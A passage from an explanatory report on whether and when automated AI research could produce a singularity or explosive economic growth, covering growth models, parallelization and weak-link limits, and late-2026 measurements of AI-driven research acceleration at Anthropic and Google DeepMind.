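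A singularity therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the rounds must shrink towards zero quickly enough. If they last 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, halving each time, they all fit into two years, and even a small fixed gain per round produces a singularity. If they last 12 months, 6, 4, 3 and so on (12 divided by the number of the round), the first hundred take about five years and the first thousand about seven and a half, and they never all finish.

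Ord thinks it very unlikely that companies could make the rounds of improvement arbitrarily short. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but this changes only a small part of what makes it good at research. Training a better model takes months, and developing a new way to make chips can take decades. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the ninth doubling takes about 16 days and the twentieth about 19 hours, whereas the largest training runs now last three months or more. Companies can improve a model repeatedly without retraining it from scratch, but nobody knows how much they could gain that way.

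Li and colleagues get the same result by adding a delay between discovering an improvement and deploying it. Any fixed delay, however short, removes the singularity from their models, whatever the value of r. During each delay period, only systems built from earlier discoveries are running, so they can make only limited progress. Growth can still be extreme. With a three-month delay and r at 1.39, the number of doublings eventually doubles about every six months. The proof assumes that every improvement is delayed, so it doesn't cover a system that can use some improvements instantly.

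Ord thinks an intelligence explosion would more likely pass through three phases. Progress would accelerate as machines shortened the rounds, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once the rounds could get no shorter, and then level off. Nothing would become infinite on any date, but the explosion could still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up never grew, each year would still bring a decade's worth of progress.

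It would also be hard to tell how far the acceleration would go while it was happening. If a measure of AI ability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, its growth rate would be rising, but continuing the pattern would not lead to a singularity. Even an infinite METR time horizon, which some of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* expect, would show only that an AI system could do the kinds of task in the test with perfect reliability. The system could still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

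### How many researchers can work at once

The equation also puts no limit on the rate of progress if enough researchers work at the same time. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of about 20 million top researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's systems. If these replaced 2,000 people, research effort would rise 10,000-fold. According to the equation, progress would immediately become 400,000 times faster with λ at 1.40, and 100 times faster even with λ at 0.5. The 17-month calculation omits this jump because it starts from the current pace.

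Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that no such jump is possible. Unlike a second identical factory, which doubles output, a second research team adds nothing if it discovers the same algorithm as the first. Extra researchers help only if somebody can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. In Trammell's example, no number of engineers can double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to test one change before they know what to try next.

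AI research has similar limits. Many experiments have steps that must run in order, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't speed up any one of them. Millions of automated researchers would also have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. Copies of the same model tend to share biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

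The limits can move. Better simulators, faster chips and software for coordinating teams of AI agents all let more researchers work usefully at once. Trammell calls these parallelization technology. The outcome then depends on how quickly it improves, even if r is above 1:

| How fast parallelization technology improves | What happens after full automation |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort grows | The explosion that the usual equation predicts |
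| Faster than technology in general, but more slowly than research effort | A slower explosion |
| Only fast enough to sustain exponential growth | Faster growth that does not keep accelerating |

So in Trammell's model, too, there is no explosion if r is below 1, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. Trammell still thinks automating research would probably cause a technological explosion. AI researchers can share code and records instantly and don't need years of training, so the switch from people to machines might bring a large one-time improvement in coordination.

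Nobody has measured how quickly the limit rises, and past data are of little help because human research teams rarely grew fast enough to reach it. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing when extra agents stop helping. A laboratory could run that experiment now, and the result would be a better guide to the speed of an explosion than another estimate of r from old papers.

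### A spread of dates

Even if none of these limits applied and we knew r exactly, the date would still be uncertain, because discoveries come at unpredictable times. Li and colleagues modelled this by letting discoveries arrive at random, with each one multiplying the quality of software by a fixed factor. Better software makes the next discovery likely to come sooner. Whether an explosion happens still depends on whether r is above 1, but the randomness produces a range of possible dates instead of a single one.

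They illustrated this with the same values of λ and β as Chan and colleagues and the same initial pace of progress. The smooth equation then reaches infinity after 16.65 months. With random discoveries, the spread depends on how large each one is:

| Each discovery multiplies software quality by | Average time to infinity | 90 percent range | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 months | Almost zero |
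| 1.1 | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 months | 0.7% |
| 2 | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 months | 14% |
| 10 | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 months | 20% |

Li and colleagues stress that these numbers illustrate their theorems and are not forecasts of AI development. Nobody knows how large a typical discovery is, and the model leaves out shortages of computing power and data.

The range of likely dates never narrows relative to the time left, because after each discovery the rest of the process is a faster copy of the whole. If each discovery doubles software quality, the expected wait for the singularity is always 4.2 times the expected time to the next doubling, with a 90 percent range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. That range shrinks from about 22 months when doublings take 4.5 months to five months when they take one.

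Uncertainty about r matters even more, because values just above 1 imply extremely long waits. Li and colleagues used a distribution of r matching Ho and Whitfill's interval for computer vision and kept only values above 1. The median wait was 17.3 months, with a 15 percent chance of waiting more than five years and a 7 percent chance of more than ten. Although every case ends in an explosion, the average wait was infinite.

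An explosion might also be hard to recognise in time. Li and colleagues imagined an ideal observer who sees every discovery as it happens and must decide whether progress is accelerating or steady, with at most a 5 percent chance of error. If each discovery improves software by 1 percent, the observer needs 130 of them, which takes 6.6 months on average and leaves about ten months before the singularity. If each discovery doubles software quality, the observer needs nine, which takes 17.3 months on average and leaves 1.7 months.

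## From AI research to the whole economy: explosive growth or weak links

An intelligence explosion would begin inside a few AI companies. It would change the growth rate of the whole economy only if AI also took over much other work, or made inventions that raised everyone else's productivity. Economists disagree about how quickly this would happen. In one model from 2026, output becomes infinite about six years after AI takes over software research. In another, annual growth rises only from 2 percent to 2.5 percent by 2075.

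The argument goes back to *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, the economist behind the idea production function. The paper treats AI as the latest stage of automation that began at least 200 years ago. In its model, machines can take over tasks in research as well as in production. If machines do everything, more output buys more machines, which produce more ideas, which raise output again, and growth can reach infinity at a finite date.

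But a few essential tasks may resist automation. In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol noticed that when industries improve quickly, their products get cheaper and take a shrinking share of spending, so overall growth drifts towards the pace of the slowest industries. The same could happen in an economy full of AI. Charles Jones calls the slow tasks weak links. His example, which Conversable Economist quotes, is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed.

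The importance of weak links depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which Nordhaus also used but which here applies to tasks. When σ is 1, enough of one task can always make up for too little of another. When σ is below 1, a shortage of one task can limit output even if the supply of every other task is infinite. The model that explodes in six years sets σ at 1, and the slow one sets it at 0.3. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement between the two camps to weak links.

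### A sum that has to exceed 1

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, worked out when an economy with σ at 1 would explode. Growth keeps accelerating if

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

Each f is the share of workers' tasks that AI takes over in one part of the economy. Each β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find there, as in the idea production function with λ = 1. Capital's share of income, α, is about a third.

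| Term | What AI helps to do | β | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| f_Y | Produce goods and services | – | 1 × f_Y |
| f_S/β_S | Improve AI software | about 1 | 1 × f_S |
| f_H/β_H | Improve computer hardware | 0.2 | 5 × f_H |
| f_A/((1−α)β_A) | All other research | 3.1 | 0.48 × f_A |

The sum comes from treating the amount of AI labour as the product of the money spent on chips, the computing that a dollar buys, and how well the software uses it. If AI labour grows by 1 percent, output rises by f_Y percent, which pays for more chips. Effort in software research rises by f_S percent, which eventually makes the software f_S/β_S percent better. Hardware likewise improves by f_H/β_H percent. Other research raises productivity across the economy by f_A/β_A percent, and dividing by 1−α accounts for the extra buildings and machines that a richer economy adds. Together these effects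 increase AI labour again. If they add up to more than 1 percent, each round of growth is bigger than the one before.

The values of β for hardware and for other research come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. Between 1971 and 2014, chips went through about 21 doublings and research effort went through only about four, so β for hardware is roughly 0.2 (four divided by 21). Returns to chip research therefore did not diminish steeply, even though its productivity fell 18-fold, a fall Thorstad cites against a singularity. For the US economy as a whole, β is 3.1, so doubling the level of technology without slowing progress takes 3.1 doublings of research effort, or nearly nine times as many researchers.

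With these values, surprisingly little automation is enough. If AI takes over the same share of tasks everywhere, the four contributions add up to about 7.5 times that share, which passes 1 at 13 percent. If AI automates only software and hardware research, the threshold is 17 percent, and if it automates only hardware research, the threshold is 20 percent. If it automates only software research, the total reaches 1 only when AI does all of that research, the borderline case r = 1 from the debate about AI laboratories.

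Growth also speeds up well before the threshold. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that automating 8 percent of tasks would be enough to double the steady growth rate.

This result depends mostly on hardware, whose β describes decades when engineers could keep shrinking transistors. If β_H were 1, like software's, the 13 percent would become 29 percent. The condition also leaves out delays, such as the time needed to build factories for a new generation of chips, so it shows whether the loop strengthens itself but not how long each cycle takes.

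### Six years, or no explosion

To get a date, Davidson and colleagues simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in every other sector. The sum is then

0.05 + 1/1 + 0.05/0.2 + 0.05 × 0.48 = 1.32

and output becomes infinite within six years. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, as the AI Futures forecasters expect, that leads to 2033. According to Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, Anton Korinek, one of the model's four authors, warns that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years. The two figures need not conflict, because growth would be explosive for some time before the formula reached infinity.

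The result is sensitive to β_S. If ideas for better AI software get harder to find twice as fast, β_S doubles to 2, the second term falls from 1 to 0.5, and the sum drops to 0.82. Growth then no longer explodes, even though AI still does all the software research. The explosion requires β_S to be below about 1.5, which corresponds to an r above about 0.68.

Most estimates of r from past data are higher than that. But when Ho and Whitfill assumed that laboratories could not get more computing for experiments, their estimates fell to between 0.4 and 0.63, which would rule out an explosion in this model. The comparison is slightly unfair because the model assumes that growing output keeps funding new chips. Still, no one has measured β_S well enough to know whether it is above or below 1.5.

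Davidson and colleagues describe the six-year figure as a back-of-the-envelope calculation that leaves out bottlenecks. They add that if the sum is only slightly above 1, infinity may be many decades away. The date depends on how far above 1 the sum is, so a forecaster who knows only that it exceeds 1 can't say much about this century.

### Who did the work after 1950

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) examines how much of US growth since 1950 came from machines taking over tasks. This required the share of tasks that machines did in each decade, which no statistical office collects. Jones and Tonetti had OpenAI's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in several industries and estimate how far machines had taken over each one. By these estimates, the share for private business as a whole rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. In an average year,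 machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did.

They then split the growth of total factor productivity into two parts:

growth = (people and everything else) + (capital's share of income) × (how much faster machines improve than people)

For private business between 1950 and 2023, the figures are roughly 1.2 = −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6. People hardly got better at their tasks, while machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster. The figure for people excludes gains from more education, which the official statistics have already removed. Jones and Tonetti think today's graduates would probably not be much better than those of 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer.

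Handing a task to a machine adds nothing to productivity at first, because firms switch when the machine costs the same as the worker. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving and the worker would not have. Jones and Tonetti estimated that if machines had improved just as fast but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of productivity growth would have disappeared. Machines would have become extremely good at a third of the tasks, but the other two-thirds would have limited overall growth.

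These numbers are sensitive to the assumptions behind them. If machines took over tasks at half the rate the chatbot estimated, the gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1, and nearly all the growth is attributed to the other part of the sum. If σ is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the 87 percent becomes 57 percent. An earlier abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), put the gap at 5 points or more, and a summary of a February talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), credited automation with about half of past growth. Jones and Tonetti call the paper preliminary and warn that the numbers may change.

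If the finding is roughly right, machines have in one sense been the main source of growth for 70 years, which complicates the idea that human ingenuity alone drove growth before the singularity. But people designed those machines. The accounting shows whether people or machines did the work, and can't separate a better lathe from the ideas of the engineers who improved it.

Research was never purely human either. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) counts microscopes, telescopes and particle accelerators as machines that already do research tasks, and they have long outperformed human senses. People were the only contributors to new ideas that nobody could multiply at will. A growth forecast needs only this claim, not the stronger one that all ideas came from people alone. The weaker claim also means that machines can take over research task by task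 for a century without any date on which they clearly take the lead.

### Infinite software, 2 percent more output

Before projecting growth, Jones and Tonetti tried a simple thought experiment. Machines become infinitely good at some tasks, and nothing else changes. If those tasks account for a share s of spending, output is multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The table shows the gain for two cases.

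| What machines do infinitely well | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All software work (2% of output) | 0.7% | 2% | 6% | infinite |
| Half of the work people do (a third of output) | 14% | 50% | 238% | infinite |

At their preferred σ of 0.3, machines that do half of human work infinitely well raise output by less than a fifth. This understates the gain, because the calculation assumes that displaced workers stay idle instead of moving to tasks where they are still needed. The last column matters more for the dispute, because with σ at 1, as in the model of Davidson and colleagues, perfecting even a small set of tasks makes output infinite.

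Jones and Tonetti have two reasons for choosing a low σ. First, estimates of how easily machines replace labour are almost always below 1, often between 0.3 and 0.7, and σ should be lower still because those estimates include some switching of tasks from people to machines. Second, computers' share of business income fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to about 3 percent, even though a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Computing became so cheap that the total paid for it shrank relative to everything else.

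The objection that elasticities measured when machines were less capable are a poor guide to AI is weaker here than it was against Quiggin and Nordhaus. This model counts a machine learning a new task as automation, which has its own rate, while σ only describes how well an abundance of one task makes up for a shortage of another. Even excellent drawings from a more capable AI can't make up for a lack of bricklayers. AI may learn to lay bricks, but how soon it does so is a matter of the automation rate, not σ.

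In their projections, Jones and Tonetti assume that automation speeds up research, which in turn speeds up automation. They ran the model twice, once with machines improving at the rate they have across private business and once with machines everywhere improving as fast as in the computer industry.

| | Like past business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
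| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Infinite income | not for at least 75 years | before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

In the first run, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be if growth continued at its present rate. The second run reaches a finite-time singularity, but only after about 40 years. It also starts with growth at 4.2 percent, about twice the actual US rate, and no such jump had happened by 2026.

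In the middle version of both runs, capital's share of income stays roughly stable while growth accelerates. Machines get cheaper as they improve, which lowers the share, but new automation raises it again. Growth could therefore explode without triggering Nordhaus's capital-share test.

### How fast automation would have to advance

The two sides disagree less than their headline results suggest. Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks are important. They write that with σ below 1, a growing stock of AI workers would become less and less valuable, and growth caused by AI would trail off. But they argue that AI can avoid this slowdown by taking over new tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti agree that the feedback eventually overcomes the bottlenecks unless some essential tasks must always be done by people.

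Their paper makes it possible to put a rough number on "fast enough". They have their own version of the sum that must exceed 1, which they call Φ:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1−σ)) / 3%

Here x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5 percent is their guess at how fast people improve, and 3 percent is the starting growth rate of the economy. With σ at 0.3, Φ passes 1 when x is 1.75 percent a year, slightly above the historical rate of 1.7 percent.

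So the cautious projection is almost exactly at the threshold for an explosion. With σ at 0.5, the historical rate gives a Φ of 1.3, which is above the threshold. The paper therefore leaves open the possibility that growth explodes. Its firmer result is that an explosion takes a long time to build up, since even an x of 4 percent, which puts Φ at about 2, leaves infinity decades away.

For explosive growth in the next decade, automation would have to go much faster than that. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes what this might look like. Korinek and Charles Jones come from opposite sides of this dispute, and both now work for Anthropic. In the paper's extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and US growth reaches 15 percent a year. Workers receive 45 percent of income instead of 60, and almost a fifth of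 cognitive workers are unemployed. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030.

If cognitive work is about half of what people do, then in the extreme scenario machines take over roughly a quarter of all human work in four years. That is about 7 percent a year, four times the historical rate. The two men can share a model because they disagree mainly about its inputs.

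Other forecasters also trace the disagreement to the speed of automation. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) responds to a talk in which Charles Jones presented a fast scenario, with growth reaching 13 percent by 2040. Its author found much of the talk sensible but expects at least 30 percent by then, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) add that a rapid burst of automation would raise output sharply while it was under way, on top of any lasting feedback. They considered nine objections to explosive growth, including bottlenecks and regulation, and concluded that none decisively rules it out.

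Even in a model with bottlenecks, explosive growth can begin before most tasks are automated. In the model behind Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth may exceed 20 percent a year when AI does only 30 percent of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires automating 50 to 70 percent of tasks. The model's builders were surprised by how robust the result was.

The pace of past automation is a reason to distrust the lowest thresholds. Since 1950, machines have taken over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, or 13 percent about every eight years, without setting off explosive growth. Davidson and colleagues could fairly answer that tractors don't help design tractors, whereas one improvement in AI software can make AI better at thousands of tasks at once. But computers have helped design chips for decades. The 13 percent figure is best read as the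 threshold that would apply if there were no weak links.

Weak links also limit research itself. In Benjamin Jones's model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines. Making the machines 10 percent better speeds up progress by 10 percent times their share of the budget, or 2 percent if they take a fifth of it. That share shrinks as the machines improve, which limits how much better machines alone can speed up progress.

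Widening the range of tasks that machines can do helps far more. If σ between research tasks is also 0.3, AI becomes infinitely good at half of them, and the laboratory moves its people to the other half, his equations imply that research goes 2.7 times as fast as with people alone. If AI takes over nine-tenths of the tasks, research goes 27 times as fast. The remaining human tasks still limit the speed of research, but it can be high because everyone works on them. But Benjamin Jones warns of a "double bottleneck", because the resulting ideas then have to be used in an economy with weak links of its own.

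### The tasks that never leave human hands

Jones and Tonetti list some jobs that people seem likely to keep for several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. If 5 percent of tasks stayed human forever and machines became infinitely good at the rest, output would rise about 3.6-fold, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, perhaps 0.5 percent a year, so there would be no singularity.

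If machines eventually learn every task, growth explodes. In an intermediate case, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and the outcome depends on Φ. Past data cannot show which case is right, so Jones and Tonetti simulated all three. In the simulation based on past business, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Whether some essential task stays human forever determines whether this economy ever has a singularity, but it has almost no effect on growth this century. The pace at which machines take over the next tasks matters far more for forecasting the date than which task comes last.

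Charles Jones applies this reasoning to his own forecast in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. He expects the large gains to come late, because machines have to take over the vast majority of weak links before growth speeds up. In the published article, he still allows that growth could rise above 5 percent a year if AI removes nearly all the weak links. He also points out that weak links may make the dangers arrive sooner, because someone who uses AI to hack the financial system has to break only one link, while helping an economy means improving every link.

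There is also the case that Trammell and Korinek single out, in which machines take over production completely while people still do the research. They find that this alone would raise growth dramatically in a wide range of models. How dramatic it would be depends on how much each machine produces. Using Jones and Tonetti's figures, take an economy that invests 20 percent of its output, owns capital worth two and a half years of output and loses 5 percent of that capital to wear each year. With labour no longer a limit, it grows at

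0.20/2.5 − 0.05 = 3%

If each unit of capital becomes twice as productive, economic growth rises to 11 percent, and if it becomes three times as productive, growth rises to 19 percent. The doubling takes about seven years if machines improve by 10 percent a year, and about 17 years if they improve by 4 percent.

Growth in this economy becomes explosive and keeps rising, but, as in Nordhaus's supply model, it never becomes infinite at a finite date, because people still set the pace of invention. Explosive growth therefore requires robots that can build houses, mine copper and repair each other, but not AI that automates research. A faster intelligence explosion would help only by leading to those robots sooner.

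### Ten times richer in fifteen years

The economist Alex Imas directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind. He and fellow economist Ben Moll expect an explosion in what AI can do and think it has already started, but their answer to the question in the title of *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) is "Probably not". They consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and call 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline, though they say this is not a forecast.

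They suggest asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, and then working out the growth rate. Twice as rich means growth of 4.7 percent a year. Ten times as rich means 16.6 percent, and another 15 years at that rate makes people a hundred times as rich as today. Growth would not jump overnight, so reaching ten times in 15 years would require growth above 16.6 percent in the later years. The exercise is useful for showing people who think 15 percent growth is modest how large it is. But it relies on intuition, and a farmer in 1700 would have found today's incomes equally hard to believe.

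Moll and Imas agree that a textbook model can produce explosive growth, but they argue that this can happen soon only if five assumptions all hold. First, AI has to automate work quickly across the whole economy. Second, people have to keep spending heavily on the things it automates. Third, someone has to buy the output, and firms have to invest to produce it. Fourth, AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy too much. Fifth, AI has to automate research so that technological progress itself accelerates sharply.

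The second assumption is the weak-links argument applied to consumer spending. If AI makes legal advice nearly free, people will not spend the money they save on a thousand times more legal advice. They may want a bigger house on scarce land, or something they value because a person provides it. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with Imas and Phil Trammell, suggests that this "relational sector" may stay scarce. Spending then moves to the parts of the economy where AI has raised output least.

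As the third assumption shows, most of these models ignore demand. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that output in the Anthropic scenarios depends only on supply, not on whether anyone could afford to buy it. If one cognitive worker in five had no job, businesses might have trouble selling 15 percent more each year. Governments could respond by giving people money, but the model leaves that out too.

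Requiring all five assumptions seems too strict. Trammell and Korinek's result suggests that an economy could do without the fifth if robots took over production, and firms might make up for missing consumer demand by building ever more data centres and factories. But the first two are hard to avoid, and both concern how quickly AI spreads through work that has little to do with software.

Moll has bet on his view, on terms published in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). He and Andrew Ho win unless US output per person grows by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a slump would not be enough. William MacAskill, whose work with Moorhouse predicted a rapid handover in research, took the other side with two partners. They risk $60,000 to win $240,000, a fair bet for someone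 who gives such a year a 20 percent chance. They could lose and still be right about an explosion, because even when Jones and Tonetti assume the whole economy improves like the computer industry, growth does not reach 15 percent until after 2040.

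## How much of research AI systems did by late 2026

Moll's bet may take until 2033 to settle, because output would be among the last things to change. If machines are taking over from people, AI companies should notice it first in their own research. By late 2026, several of them were publishing figures on how much of their research AI did, and Anthropic had let outside researchers examine its records.

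### What the companies count

| Company | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Approved code that AI wrote | Over 80% in May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Research and development work that AI did with only high-level supervision | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August |
| OpenAI | Agent-workdays for each human workday | 3.1 |
| Google DeepMind | Code changes that AI completed | 91.3% in September 2026 |
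| Google DeepMind | Code changes that took fewer than three rounds of human instruction | 11.9% in September 2026 |

The share of code is the least informative of these measures, because AI can write all the code while a person still makes the decisions. The two Google figures show how large that difference can be. Huxiu, a Chinese business site, explains that in the other 88 percent of changes people set the direction, corrected the AI several times or rewrote important parts. But the cut-off is so strict that the 88 percent would include a week's work that an agent did after three short instructions from a researcher.

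OpenAI's ratio measures how much agents work, which can rise without speeding up research. Anthropic's 26 percent comes closest to measuring how much research has passed from people to AI systems. It has also changed fastest, rising from almost nothing in five months, according to Chan and colleagues. If the share keeps rising by five percentage points a month, it will reach 100 percent in November 2027. If it follows an S-shaped curve, as the spread of new technologies often does, it will pass 90 percent around January 2027. Two data points aren't enough to tell which curve is right, or whether the last tasks will be much harder than the first.

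None of these figures gives the speed of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. In a July note, METR (2026) estimated what that would mean for a researcher's total output. If researchers used to spend half their time on coding, a standard formula gives

8^0.5 = 2.83

so they get nearly three times as much done. If coding took only a third of their time, the same formula gives exactly 2. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, so it overstates the gain if AI writes longer or worse code. It may understate the gain if AI also helps with the rest of the job.

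Surveys give lower estimates. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent thought AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and about three times as fast. METR doubted even these figures, partly because its own staff gave lower ones. In its review, METR (2026) also criticized a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report, citing the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

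An experiment should measure AI's effect on programmers better than a survey, but METR's latest one had three problems (METR, 2026). It lost developers who refused to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who took part, and it could not reliably measure how long some developers spent on each task. So by 2026 the people best placed to measure the effect still had no trustworthy estimate of it.

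### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR therefore tried to measure progress itself. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, it had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

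The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times.

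Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choices made in the analysis, and that including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR had two possible explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

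In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI), Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. The company's unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend, but outsiders can't test them.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, and 80 percent of that is about 0.7. AI alone would therefore account for a 1.7-fold speed-up, the figure that led Lifland and colleagues to move their forecasts to 2027. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing could not explain the acceleration. This does not by itself rule out Tadepalli's explanation that the company also gave its researchers more computing for experiments. METR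 also thought other causes had probably contributed to the initial pickup in late 2025.

The 80 percent figure is the least reliable in the assessment, but it matters most for dating a singularity. A company that doubles its pace with AI may be able to do so again with the next model, whereas doubling it by reorganising teams is a one-time gain.

### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra reasons that if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have sped up the researchers by more than a factor of two. AI models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. If each normally contributes half of the progress and only the methods speed up, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If methods normally contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra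 uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration AI caused.

Finding better methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing stays on its usual path, researchers' labour has to rise by the square of the desired gain, so a gain of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Researchers have also been using up the easier ideas faster than before, so keeping up the new pace takes even more labour. Cotra estimates that the total increase needed is roughly 10 times, close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic staff informally report from internal models.

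She stresses that this is like each researcher living through ten days for every day outside the company, which is very different from having ten times as many colleagues. Such a speedup is hard to reconcile with METR's surveys, even allowing for better models since May. Either Anthropic's researchers had become far more productive than technical workers elsewhere, or one of the steps in the calculation is wrong. The most doubtful is the squaring step, which assumes that labour counts for half of research effort. If it counts for two-thirds, a threefold improvement in methods needs only 5.2 times the labour, not 9 times.

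Cotra's reasoning also makes it harder to interpret progress that stays at twice the old rate. Ideas keep getting harder to find, and a company can't hire people much faster than it used to, so AI has to keep becoming more helpful just to maintain that rate.

### Redactions and a threshold

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could accelerate other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on the missing evidence. METR said much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

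According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic removed the analysis of individual bottlenecks. METR saw data that bear on whether limited computing for experiments, or some task that only people can do, would halt the feedback. Outside readers can't check METR's conclusion, which makes it harder for them to forecast a date.

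Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much. The company meets it if it observes or expects progress at that rate and AI is plausibly the cause. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably but put the factor below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the numbers in that version that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

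In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In early November Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that it already had. On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

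An expectation is weaker evidence than a measurement, and outsiders can't check it. Still, the disagreement over which month Anthropic crossed the threshold matters little, because nobody can distinguish 1.97 from 2 with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Any singularity date that depended on a measured rate of progress would have the same problem, since the rate would probably pass the threshold long before anyone could be sure it had.

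### Google's steady line

Google DeepMind reached nearly the opposite conclusion about its own research. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" and reported that people remained involved even where AI had taken over parts of the work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

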